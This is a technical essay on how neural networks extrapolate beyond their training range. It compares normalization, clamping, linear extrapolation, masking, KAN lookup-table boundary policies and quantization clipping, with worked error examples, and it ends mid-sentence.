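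Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer, anywhere in an infinitely wide network, keeps the expected output bounded for every possible input. For any network without one, in the class they analyse, some training set makes the expected output grow without limit. In the idealized setting, the expected prediction is

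$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\, y$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and targets, and $\Theta$ is the kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one input changes the output at another. Only the first factor depends on the new input $x$. Without normalization it can grow with the size of $x$. With normalization it has a ceiling, so the whole product does too.

The theorem assumes that the network is trained to convergence on squared error and that the kernel matrix $\Theta(X, X)$ is not degenerate. The main proof covers ReLU-type activations, and an extension covers almost all popular activations. The result applies to the average over random initializations, not to each individual network.

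A simpler argument applies to finite networks. The normalized vector has length at most $\sqrt{n}$, so the output of the later layers is bounded unless some connection bypasses the normalization. But this bound depends on the later weights, which could be enormous. Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound holds for all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, so a guarantee has to account for how training chooses the weights. Their own bound grows with the number of training points and may be loose, so an engineer can't use it to find the largest voltage that a controller could send to a motor.

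One experiment tested two-layer ReLU networks on a sinusoid, a straight line and a quadratic, using five random seeds. Outside their range, networks without normalization continued the local trend. Networks with normalization levelled off quickly, wherever it was placed, which made their predictions wrong on the straight line.

Normalization worked better on a practical task, predicting a measure of protein structure from nine chemical features. The training proteins all had surface areas below 20,000 square ångströms, and the test proteins were larger. Normalized networks explained 50% of the variance on the larger proteins, against 31% for the standard network. On proteins of familiar size they explained 59–60%, against 58%, so an ordinary validation set would have shown little difference between them. This is good evidence that normalization prevents extreme predictions, but it still left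 half the variance on the larger proteins unexplained.

### Classifiers far from the data

A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each of $K$ classes and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula, $e^{f_k} / \sum_r e^{f_r}$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In a ReLU network, each score eventually changes linearly with distance along a ray, so the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin. If two classes start with equal scores and their slopes differ by 0.5 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20.

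*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the probability a ReLU network assigns to one class approaches 1 along almost every ray. The only condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in an outer region, which is very likely in a normally trained network. A rule that refuses inputs below a minimum confidence would therefore accept these inputs.

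They also tested how far random noise images had to be scaled up before a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%, because the combination of pixel values was as strange as before even though each value was now in range.

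In radial basis function classifiers, all scores instead go to zero as the input moves away from the training data, so all classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away this happens. For example, with 10 classes, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.2 units from the nearest training point.

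### Drift towards the best constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often become less committed as inputs get stranger. Their predictions drift towards the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that minimizes average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

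The constant a network reverts to depends on its loss function. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. With squared error, it is the average training target. A network that predicts a mean and a spread reverts to the overall mean and a wide spread.

The evidence covers eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches of everyday objects, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new customers. For each test set, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, with a score of 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if they were perfectly separated. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. This distance generally fell as the score rose, for image and text networks and for all three loss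 functions tested. The review data is weaker evidence because the shifted set contained only reviews the model had misclassified, and a model is often unsure about those anyway.

The researchers' explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. Unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominate the output. When they replaced the signal near the end of the network with zeros, the output was close to the optimal constant.

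Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Digits altered to fool the classifier produced larger signals than normal digits and moved predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces reverted to its constant under blur but predicted higher ages under speckled noise. They suspect the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles.

### How both findings can hold

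The two results describe different ways of leaving the training data. In a ReLU network, signal strength depends roughly on the size of the input and on how well it lines up with the directions that the layers respond to. Moving outward along a ray increases the size without changing the alignment, so the signal grows. Blurring a photograph keeps the pixels in their normal range but reduces the alignment, so the signal shrinks. An unfamiliar image with a third of the usual alignment produces about a third of the usual signal, but if a fault also multiplied its pixel values by 8, the signal would be almost three times as strong as usual.

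Hein and colleagues' measurements show both effects. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on smoothed noise, which is the pattern Kang and colleagues describe. The same kind of network reached 99.9% confidence on noise with scaled-up pixel values.

Rocha and colleagues also attribute the drift to normalization layers, which limit the signal, and to the softmax, whose probabilities cannot exceed 1. But normalization can't be necessary, because Kang and colleagues saw signals shrink in a similar way in networks with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with no normalization. An unnormalized network that predicts a quantity from a few sensor readings has neither limit, so its output is more likely to keep rising or falling in a straight line as the input moves further out of range.

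Drift towards a constant can be harder to notice. If a temperature forecast reverts to the yearly average of 14 °C on every unfamiliar day, a range check on the output won't catch it. Rocha and colleagues consider this the more dangerous failure in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible value than an absurd one.

### Why more data inside the range doesn't fix the tails

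Data from one range can't establish what happens outside it. Suppose electricity demand rises with temperature up to 40 °C, where the record ends. Above that, demand might keep rising, or it might level off because every air conditioner is already running. Both possibilities fit the record equally well, however many readings it contains, so which one the network predicts effectively depends on its architecture's default behavior. Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason.

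Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with a ReLU network of 12 units, using 5, 10, 25 and then 150 training points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the breakpoints were better placed, since the number in use rose only from 10 to 12. Outside the range there was still no data to place breakpoints, and even a perfect fit inside would still leave an error of $(x-3)^2$ beyond $x = 3$.

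The absolute value $|x|$ is a useful control. It consists of two straight lines, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, and if the training range includes the corner at zero, the network extrapolates with almost no error. For functions with more corners, the training data has to include every one. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but after training on three it would not produce the other 47.

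A network's architecture affects which functions it extrapolates well. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths into one network. Outside the training range, its mean squared error on a sine wave was 0.082, compared with 1.172 for a standard sigmoid network. On a tanh curve, which the standard network's flat tails already matched, its error was higher, at 0.0076 compared with 0.0018. On electricity data, it reduced the error by 23% for the shortest extrapolation window but by only 1% for the longest.

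## Clamping, linear extrapolation and zeroing compared on the same inputs

An engineer can override a network's default behaviour with an explicit rule such as clamping, linear extrapolation or masking. If the reading is correct, simple algebra gives the largest possible error under each of these three rules at a given distance beyond the range. False readings need a separate calculation and can change which rule is best.

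### Error bounds

Let $f$ be the true function, $g$ the fitted one, $b$ the upper end of the calibration range and $b + d$ the input. The fit may already have a small error at the boundary, $e_0 = |g(b) - f(b)|$.

Clamping returns $g(b)$. If the slope of $f$ is never steeper than $L$ between $b$ and $b + d$, the true value can move at most $Ld$ away from $f(b)$, so

$$|g(b) - f(b+d)| \le e_0 + L d$$

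Linear extrapolation returns $g(b) + g'(b)\,d$. It starts with the same boundary error. The fitted slope may also be wrong, by $e_1 = |g'(b) - f'(b)|$, and the resulting error grows in proportion to the distance. The true function may also bend away from its tangent. If its second derivative is at most $M$ in size, Taylor's theorem limits that gap to $\tfrac12 M d^2$:

$$|g(b) + g'(b)\,d - f(b+d)| \le e_0 + e_1 d + \tfrac12 M d^2$$

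Suppose that $f(x) = r(x) + h(x)$, where the rest of the system computes $r$ correctly and the learned component should supply $h$. Masking the component leaves an output of $r(b+d)$, so the error is $|h(b+d)|$, the size of the contribution the component should have made.

$L$ and $M$ describe the true function outside the data, so they have to come from other knowledge. Limits on slope are sometimes available. For example, a hydrologist may assume that one extra millimetre of rain adds at most one millimetre of runoff. Clamping a rainfall reading 30 mm above the record then adds at most 30 mm of error. Limits on curvature are harder to justify, and they matter more because they are multiplied by the square of the distance.

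Just beyond the boundary, the squared term is tiny, so if the fit is accurate at $b$, linear extrapolation beats clamping whenever the fitted slope has the right sign and is less than twice the true slope. This condition is lenient, but slopes are harder to fit than values. If the fit errs by 0.02 in opposite directions at two points 0.1 apart, the slope between them is wrong by 0.4. At a distance of 5, that alone adds 2.0 to the error.

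Linear extrapolation also has to be programmed explicitly. *Extrapolation tips and tricks*, a page in the documentation for the Python library SciPy, warns that a "natural" cubic spline does not continue linearly. Its second derivative is zero at the boundary, but the software extends the last cubic piece, so the curve starts bending again immediately. If the second derivative rises from −0.6 to 0 over a last piece of width 1, then at a distance $d$ past the boundary the curve departs from the tangent by $0.1 d^3$, which is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 100 at a distance of 10.

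### The same inputs under each rule

In these examples the network fits the true function perfectly within its range, so all the error comes from the response.

Suppose $f(x) = x + 0.2x^2$ has a calibration range of −2 to 2, with a simpler model supplying $x$ and the learned component supplying $0.2x^2$. For an input of 3, the true value is 4.8. Clamping returns $f(2) = 2.8$, an error of 2.0. The slope at 2 is 1.8, so linear extrapolation returns 4.6, an error of 0.2. Masking sets the learned component to zero and returns 3, an error of 1.8.

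For $f(x) = \tanh x$ with a calibration range of −1 to 1 and an input of 4, the true value is 0.999. Clamping returns 0.762, an error of 0.24. The slope at 1 is 0.42, so linear extrapolation returns 2.02, an error of 1.02. If the simpler model again supplies $x$ and the learned component supplies the difference, masking zeroes the difference and returns 4, an error of 3.00.

The final case uses the first function again, but with a faulty sensor that reads 10 when the true value is 0.5, so the correct output is 0.55. Clamping still returns 2.8, an error of 2.25. Linear extrapolation returns 17.2, an error of 16.65, and masking returns 10, an error of 9.45.

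| Error of each rule | $x + 0.2x^2$, input 3 | $\tanh x$, input 4 | $x + 0.2x^2$, reads 10, truly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the input | 2.0 | 0.24 | 2.25 |
| Extrapolate linearly | 0.2 | 1.02 | 16.65 |
| Mask the learned part | 1.8 | 3.00 | 9.45 |
| Hold the learned part at its edge value and leave the rest unclamped | 1.0 | 2.76 | 10.25 |

No rule is best in all three cases. Clamping does best when the function levels off or the reading is false, and linear extrapolation does best when the reading is real and the trend continues. The better choice also depends on how far the input is outside the range. On the tanh curve, linear extrapolation is more accurate than clamping until the input reaches about 1.9.

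The bounds are valid only for a correct reading, so they don't apply to the faulty sensor. Clamping's main advantage here is that its error stops growing. If the sensor read 10,000, clamping would still be off by 2.25, while linear extrapolation would be off by about 18,000. Masking gives little protection because the false reading still goes into the simpler model. Discarding the reading and returning the function's average over the range, 0.27 if inputs are evenly spread, would be off by only 0.28. The best rule for a mixture of true extremes and faults therefore depends on how common each is.

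Masking is most accurate when the learned part matters only locally. Suppose the true function is $x$ plus a bump of height 0.8 centred on 2, $0.8e^{-(x-2)^2}$, and the range ends at 2. At an input of 5 the bump has nearly vanished, so masking, which leaves only $x$, is almost exactly right. Linear extrapolation is off by 0.8 and clamping by 2.2.

### Clamping only part of the function

The last row of the table is a common design in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. If the software clamps only the spline, the output can still grow without limit through the base function. Two systems described as clamping out-of-range inputs can therefore make very different errors when a sensor is faulty.

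Simula's *PhysKAN*, a library for modelling physical systems, uses this design deliberately. It clamps the input to the splines but also passes the unclamped value through a parallel linear term, so that real extreme values still affect the prediction. With ordinary clamping, every sample beyond the grid adjusts the same few spline coefficients at the edge during training, which distorts predictions for normal inputs nearby. PhysKAN blocks those adjustments, so only the linear term learns from such samples.

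The distortion could be worse in a system that keeps learning during use. *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes an on-chip KAN that clamps each input's grid position and then updates the coefficients for the selected grid interval. Without a further safeguard, a sensor stuck at a huge value would keep changing the part of the curve used for the highest genuine readings.

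PhysKAN also returns a severity score with each prediction. The score is above zero when the prediction relies on out-of-range values, and it uses the absolute values of the linear weights so that contributions can't cancel. For example, if two inputs each exceed their range by 1 and have weights of 2 and −2, their excess contributions to the prediction add up to 0, but the score counts both. The score is useful because the linear term lets a false spike through in proportion to its size. Simula explains the reasoning behind the design but gives no error measurements, so I would copy the score with the most confidence.

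### Clamping between layers

Clamping one layer's outputs can guarantee that the next layer's inputs stay in range. *Sprecher Networks* (Hägg, Kohn and colleagues, 2025) combines clamping and linear extrapolation in one network. Each block applies an inner spline to its inputs, adds up the weighted results and applies an outer spline to each sum. The inner spline rises from 0 to 1 and stays at 0 below its range and 1 above it, while the outer spline continues in a straight line. With weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, the weighted sum lies between −0.2 and 1.3 for any input, before the network adds a fixed shift for each output. An engineer can therefore calculate the outer spline's input range in advance and make the spline cover it.

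Some hardware requires clamping. *KANELÉ* (Hoang, Gupta and Harris, 2025) turns every connection of a KAN into a lookup table on a reconfigurable chip. The table for a 6-bit input has only 64 entries, one for each possible value, so the design clips values to a fixed range at the network's input and after every layer. Training includes the same clipping, so later layers learn from clipped values before deployment.

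A squashing function is a softer version of the same idea. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes a design that applies tanh after each hidden layer to keep values between −1 and 1. On the earlier six-point grid, tanh moves every value above 0.69 into the last interval, so the spline has little resolution for large values. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that squashing inputs with a sigmoid makes the fitted function level off at both ends. Its own design instead uses linear functions on the two outermost intervals, which extend to infinity.

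If training data exists beyond the grid, widening the grid may help more than any of these rules. In *InKAN*, the default grid from −1 to 1 didn't cover all the training inputs, and widening it to run from −3 to 3 substantially reduced the error on the affected functions. When Hägg and colleagues let the splines' ranges follow the values during training, the average test error fell from 0.211 to 0.046, although results varied widely between random seeds.

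### Clamping several features at once

Engineers usually clamp each feature separately, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training. Suppose a network monitors a machine's voltage, current and power, and the highest values in its training data were 240 volts, 10 amps and 1,500 watts. Clamping changes a reading of 250 volts, 12 amps and 3,000 watts to 240 volts, 10 amps and 1,500 watts. Each value is now within its range, but 240 volts at 10 amps should give 2,400 watts.

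Even physically possible combinations of inputs can be absent from the calibration data. If temperature, humidity and wind speed are all above their calibration ranges, clamping gives the network the highest recorded value of each at the same time, though those values may come from three different seasons.

The error bound for clamping extends to several features by adding a term $L_i d_i$ for each one, where $e_0$ is now the network's error at the combination of clamped values. This error is usually small with one feature because the boundary is next to training data. But when several features are clamped, the resulting point may be far from any training example, so $e_0$ could be the largest term.

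Clamping also removes the evidence that an input was unusual. The software should therefore record the feature's name, original value and limit before clamping. It should also run range checks on the original features, because derived features can hide an extreme value. Simula gives the example of a large wave height multiplied by a cosine. If waves in training reached 3 metres, a false reading of 8 metres times a cosine of 0.17 gives 1.4, which looks ordinary.

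Some software returns no prediction for out-of-range inputs unless the user chooses clamping. One example is the machine-learning platform H2O's isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases (or never increases). By default, its *out_of_bounds* setting returns a missing value for inputs outside the training interval, while "clip" returns the prediction at the nearest end. A missing value can cause problems in the next program in the pipeline, but it is much harder to overlook than a clamped prediction.

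### Testing boundary conventions and policies

The test in which Kuznetsov found that the boundary convention can put clipped values out of range also compared clamping with masking. LUT-KAN replaces each spline with a table of stored values, and the test varied two settings:

- The boundary is either "closed", which includes the upper limit, or "half_open", which excludes it.
- The policy for values outside is either "clip_x", which looks up the nearest value in the table, or "zero_spline", which sets the table's contribution to zero.

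The half-open convention exists to assign every value to exactly one grid interval. With five intervals numbered 0 to 4, a value at the upper limit would land in interval 5, which doesn't exist, so LUT-KAN moves it to the next smaller number the computer can represent. That makes the lookup safe, but the value still counts as outside the range under the half-open setting.

The effect of each setting also depends on what the table stores, so the same setting can give very different results in two files. If the table stores only the spline, the base function still receives the original input under both policies, as Kuznetsov's formulas are written. If it stores the whole connection, "clip_x" clamps the input to both the spline and the base function, and "zero_spline" removes both. In the faulty-sensor example, removing both would return 0, an error of 0.55 instead of 9.45.

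The experiment used KAN layers with 10 inputs, 8 outputs and random coefficients, and was repeated with five random seeds. The tables stored only the spline, with 64 eight-bit values per grid interval. Kuznetsov clipped all test inputs to the grid's range and compared the tables' output with the original spline's.

| Boundary | Policy | Share of samples counted outside | Mean error on those samples | Largest error on those samples |
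|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Clamp | 0% | – | – |
| Closed | Zero | 0% | – | – |
| Half-open | Clamp | 10.1% | 0.00031 | 0.00066 |
| Half-open | Zero | 10.1% | 0.0245 | 0.0892 |

On the remaining samples, the mean error was about 0.00016 under every setting. For values clipped to the upper limit, zeroing removed a spline contribution that the original model would have included, making the mean error almost 80 times larger than with clamping.

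Clamped samples still had about twice the usual error because of how LUT-KAN builds its tables. The last stored point is one sixty-fourth of an interval short of the boundary. Clamping moves inputs to the boundary, where the lookup is off by that full amount, compared with half as much on average.

This is convincing evidence that the boundary convention matters, but weak evidence for clamping in general. The layers were untrained, so the absolute error sizes don't apply to a working model. More importantly, no input was beyond the grid, and Kuznetsov measured agreement with the original model rather than with the correct outputs.

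With distant inputs, the ranking could reverse. Take the earlier spline that equals 1 throughout a grid ending at 1 and then fades out:

| Input | Original spline | Error from clamping | Error from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2.2 and above | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Far from the grid, zeroing reproduces the original model's output exactly, so it would score perfectly when measured against that model. But no data supports the original model's fade to zero there. A useful test needs true target values for inputs beyond the boundary.

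### The denial-of-service detector

*LUT-Compiled Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Lightweight DoS Detection on IoT Edge Devices* (Kuznetsov, 2026) provides a more realistic test by applying the same four settings to the trained detector, which uses 78 traffic features. About 2.3% of feature values in the test set were outside the splines' range, mainly because of unusually large packet counts or durations. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 0.9887 under all four settings.

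The choice of setting made little difference on this dataset. The test set contained roughly 92,000 traffic records, so scores that are identical to four decimal places mean the settings differed by no more than about nine errors.

There are two reasons not to expect the same result elsewhere. First, F1 depends only on whether the network's output is above or below 0.5, and the detector performed about equally well with any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Most outputs must therefore be far from 0.5, so clamping, extrapolation or zeroing could change them considerably without changing the classification. In a network that predicts a quantity, the same changes would alter the prediction itself. Second, preprocessing removed outliers using a limit of three standard deviations, so the most extreme values had probably gone before the test began. In deployment, a flood of traffic produces extreme values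 that the detector has to handle.

Kuznetsov nevertheless recommends half-open boundaries with zeroing as the default when traffic may change, arguing that clamping may introduce artifacts for extreme values. Neither the F1 scores, which show no difference, nor the formulas support this. When the table stores only the spline, both policies leave the base function unclamped, so their outputs differ by a fixed amount, the spline's contribution at the edge. Zeroing therefore doesn't limit the effect of a more extreme input any better than clamping does.

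Zeroing the spline can easily make the output worse. In the earlier connection, the spline cancels the base function's 2.86 at the end of the grid, so zeroing it makes the output jump from 0 to 2.86 as soon as the input passes 3. A reading that fluctuates around this limit makes the output jump back and forth. If the correct value remains 0, then at an input of 10, zeroing the spline gives an error of 10 and clamping it gives an error of about 7.1. Clamping the base function as well would give the correct value.

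The recommended combination also produced the largest errors in the LUT-KAN experiment. That paper's version of the detector clips its features to the range −3 to 3, and Kuznetsov used closed boundaries with clamping for it. Its F1 score was 0.9898. The other paper reports the same score with half-open boundaries and zeroing at the same table size, although the two test sets differed.

Zeroing makes sense if the spline's edge value is unreliable, for example because few training samples were near the boundary. Clamping would then apply a badly fitted value to every input beyond the boundary. But Simula advises ending the grid where the data becomes sparse, which addresses that problem more directly. For a KAN whose base function was never trained to work alone, closed boundaries with clamping and a log of every clamped value are a better default than zeroing.

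### Clamping in aircraft collision avoidance

Clamping can be part of a safety-critical design, as the NNet file format illustrates. The format dates from 2016 and was originally used to describe neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Besides the network's weights, each file has fields for the minimum and maximum of every input in the training data, so that software can clamp inputs to those limits. The file also stores a mean and a range for normalizing each input. Clamping has to come before normalizing, because the limits are in the original units.

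Clamping is especially useful for networks that need formal verification. Tools such as Reluplex can prove that a network's outputs satisfy some condition for every input in a box. If the software clamps every input to that box, the outputs will satisfy the condition however strange the reading. But the proof applies to the clamped values, which may not describe the real situation.

Whether clamping is safe depends on what the input represents. If the largest distance in the training data is 60,000 feet, treating an aircraft 100,000 feet away as if it were 60,000 feet away is cautious. But if the other aircraft is flying faster than any in the training data, clamping its speed makes it seem to approach more slowly than it does. Angles need to wrap around instead of being clamped. If the network expects bearings from −180° to 180° and another system sends 350°, the aircraft is almost straight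 ahead, at −10°, but clamping places it directly behind, at 180°.

The limits also don't protect the network unless software applies them. *Module Nnet*, the documentation for the NNet reader in the CAISAR verification platform, lists the minimum and maximum values as optional, so a program can load a network with no recorded range. An engineer should check that the limits are present and that the deployed code enforces them.

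## Saturation in quantized networks

A format with few bits has a largest value, so every layer of a quantized network has to handle values beyond it. The engineer chooses this limit. Raising it clips fewer extreme values but makes every ordinary value less precise, so the choice affects accuracy even when no input is unusual.

### Range and resolution

A standard symmetric quantizer with $b$ bits clips a number to the range from $-A$ to $A$, divides it by a step $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies back:

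$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{\mathrm{clip}(x, -A, A)}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{A}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

At 4 bits the step is $A/7$, which gives 15 levels. The same two numbers come out very differently depending on $A$ and $b$:

| Setting | Step | 1.4 becomes | 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, $A = 7$ | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 bits, $A = 21$ | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 8 bits, $A = 21$ | 0.165 | 1.32 | 20.01 |

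Absolute-maximum calibration sets $A$ to the largest magnitude in the calibration data, while percentile calibration sets it lower, for example at the 99th percentile.

Rounding produces a mean squared error of about $s^2/12$, while clipping produces an error of $|x| - A$ on each value beyond the limit $A$. If activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest magnitude in a calibration sample of 100,000 will be about 4.4. At 4 bits, setting $A$ to 4.4 gives a mean squared error of 0.033. Setting it to 2.5, close to the 99th percentile of magnitudes, reduces the error to 0.013, even though about 1.2% of values are clipped. At 8 bits, the steps are so fine that the wider range gives the smaller error, 0.0001 compared with 0.0024.

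### Four-bit forecasts of market volatility

Ye measured how much this choice matters for models trained on S&P 500 stocks. Each model received 64 days of data on a stock and predicted its volatility over the next five days. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual volatility across all stocks, averaged over days, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no skill. Ye trained 560 models, covering seven architectures with ten random seeds each for every test year from 2018 to 2025. The activation ranges came from 1,024 input sequences from the year before the test year.

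At 8 bits, six of the seven architectures lost at most 0.0007 of their score. The exception, TimeMixer, lost 0.0084, or about 3%. Storing only the weights in 4 bits was also fairly harmless, with losses of at most 2.5%. The large losses came from storing the activations in 4 bits as well:

| Model | Full-precision score | Loss with absolute maximum | Loss with 99.9th percentile | Loss with 99th percentile |
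|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.181 | 11% | 3% | 5% |
| iTransformer | 0.197 | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| TSMixer | 0.490 | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | 0.490 | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| SegRNN | 0.458 | 59% | 16% | 23% |
| TimeMixer | 0.303 | 62% | 59% | 31% |

The seventh architecture, DLinear, had almost no skill to lose.

These losses are large enough that a simpler model would have been the better choice. With absolute-maximum ranges, the Transformer's score fell to 0.367 and SegRNN's fell to 0.187, both below the 0.408 of a standard regression on past volatility. SegRNN also scored below the 0.315 obtained by repeating the last five days' volatility.

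In the four worst-hit architectures, the best percentile recovered between 53% (TimeMixer) and 94% (Transformer) of the loss. These figures are upper bounds, because Ye picked the best percentile using the test-year results. The best percentile ranged from the 98th to the 99.9th across architectures.

Sometimes a single layer causes most of the loss. In the Transformer, quantizing only the layer that first encodes the input reproduced 72% of the loss. Keeping that layer at 8 bits and everything else at 4 bits cut the loss from 0.123 to 0.015, nearly as good as the best percentile. In TSMixer, the loss stayed near 0.086 whichever layer Ye kept at 8 bits. Checking layers one at a time is therefore worthwhile, but it may not find a single layer responsible.

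Ye simulated the quantization in 32-bit arithmetic, so the study measures the effect on accuracy but not the savings on real hardware.

### When the market leaves the calibration year

A percentile range clips more when activations become more extreme than they were in the calibration data. To measure the effect, Ye separated the test days on which the spread of returns across stocks exceeded the previous year's maximum. With the range set at the 99th percentile, the loss on those days was 1.5 to 3.6 times the loss on other days.

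| Loss of score | 99th percentile, ordinary days | 99th percentile, extreme days | Absolute maximum, extreme days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.094 | 0.140 | 0.266 |
| TSMixer | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.088 |
| SegRNN | 0.104 | 0.260 | 0.285 |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.095 |

On extreme days, the 99th percentile still lost less than the absolute maximum in all four architectures, although the difference was small for SegRNN. These results don't quite support Ye's claim that the narrow range's advantage disappears on such days. Ye doesn't report a similar split for the 99.9th percentile, which might do better on those days.

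In a second test, Ye measured how much of the damage in 2020 came from using ranges based on 2019 by recalibrating the same models on 2020 data, which would be impossible in deployment. With the 99th percentile, this cut TSMixer's loss by 44%, from 0.077 to 0.043, and SegRNN's by 27%, from 0.164 to 0.119.

These are shares of the total damage in 2020, including the loss that 4-bit activations cause in any year, although Ye treats them as shares of the excess. In the other seven years, the average loss was about 0.020 for TSMixer and 0.099 for SegRNN. Recalibration removed about 60% of TSMixer's 2020 loss above its average and about 70% of SegRNN's, so outdated ranges were probably the main reason 2020 was worse than other years.

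An engineer has to choose the percentile without seeing the test year. Ye tried choosing the one that reduced performance least in the validation year, the year before the test. Across the four architectures and eight years, this did 0.007 worse on average than the best choice in hindsight, and it matched or beat a fixed 99th percentile in 27 of 32 cases. The largest shortfall was 0.057, for SegRNN in the calmer market of 2021, with a percentile chosen during the turbulence of 2020.

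The rule is good enough to use as a default, but how well it works depends on how closely one year resembles the next. Ye suggests that days outside the previous year's spread could trigger a recalibration, a wider percentile or a switch to 8-bit activations. Since most of these models lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits, the switch looks like the safest of the three if the hardware allows it.

### Static and dynamic ranges

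All the 4-bit ranges in Ye's study were static. Dynamic ranges are recomputed at run time, usually to fit the largest magnitude present, so nothing is clipped. However, when one value is large, the other values that share its range are rounded more coarsely.

Suppose four activations, 1.4, −0.9, 2.2 and 20, are stored in 4 bits. A static range with $A = 7$ turns them into 1, −1, 2 and 7. A dynamic range sets $A$ to 20 and turns them into 0, 0, 2.86 and 20. If the 20 is real and important, the dynamic range is better. If it comes from a faulty sensor, the dynamic range keeps the faulty value and loses most of the information in the other three.

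At 8 bits, the difference between dynamic and static ranges is usually small. For six of Ye's seven architectures, the two gave scores within 0.001 of each other. For the seventh, TimeMixer, dynamic ranges reduced the loss from 0.0084 to 0.0036. Ye didn't test dynamic ranges at 4 bits, where the choice should matter more.

Many systems combine static and dynamic ranges. Static ranges suit weights, which don't change after training, but activations depend on the input. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026) describes a language model that runs on phones and predicts a shopper's next search. The model uses static scales for weights and dynamic scales for activations, because activation statistics vary between requests. Depending on the hardware, each activation scale covers one token (a piece of text) or one channel (a fixed position in the activation vector), so a single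 outlier reduces the precision of fewer values.

The design also keeps some channels at higher precision, but only if both their values are large and quantizing them noticeably changes the model's output. This seems sensible, since a channel with one extreme value in the calibration data may not affect the prediction.

Block-scaled formats give each short run of values its own scale, so even fewer values share each one. *QuantizeLinear*, which specifies the quantization step in the ONNX model format, allows one scale per array, channel or block. The step takes the scales as input rather than computing them, so a model that uses a block-scaled format may have static or dynamic ranges, depending on the code that supplies the scales.

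That code can set a block's range at run time by dividing the largest magnitude in the block by the largest value the format can represent. For ONNX's 4-bit floating-point format, that value is 6, and the other magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. However, the "microscaling" formats store each block's scale in a type called E8M0, which, according to ONNX Runtime's developers, holds only powers of two.

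Suppose the largest value in a block is 22. The ideal scale is 22/6, or about 3.67, but the nearest available scales are 2 and 4. With a scale of 4, the 22 becomes 5.5, rounds to 6 and dequantizes to 24. With a scale of 2, it becomes 11, saturates at 6 and dequantizes to 12. Rounding a scale down can therefore cause clipping even when the code has measured the block's maximum. ONNX's *Cast*, the specification for converting between number types, rounds these scales up by default.

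A value of 1.4 in the same block is rounded to 2. In a neighbouring block whose largest value is 5, the scale is 1 and 1.4 is rounded to 1.5. The outlier reduces precision only within its own block, which is the main advantage of these formats.

### Ranges that a shift leaves partly unused

Ye's 2021 results involved a range that was too wide for the whole market. A range can also be too wide for individual channels, and the remedy is then different because channels usually share one range. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) studied this problem in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*.

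Suppose a channel's values ranged from −4 to 4 during calibration and were quantized with a step of 1, giving nine levels. If fog in the images halves the channel's spread, its values range from −2 to 2 and use only five levels. Values that were previously rounded to different levels are now rounded to the same one, so the next layer receives identical inputs. In ordinary floating point, this contraction would lose almost no information, because the steps between numbers are finer at smaller magnitudes.

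Cha and colleagues measure the loss in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the calibrated spread divided by the new one. In their test on corrupted photographs at 6 bits, a fifth of the 21,504 channels they examined lost at least half a bit, meaning their spread had shrunk to 71% or less of its calibrated size. At most 0.1% of values went past the limits, so a monitor that only counts clipped values would have missed the problem.

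Their method, QuAR, adjusts each channel just before quantization and leaves the quantizer alone. Let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ be the channel's mean and standard deviation in the calibration data, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ the running values in deployment. QuAR replaces $x$ with

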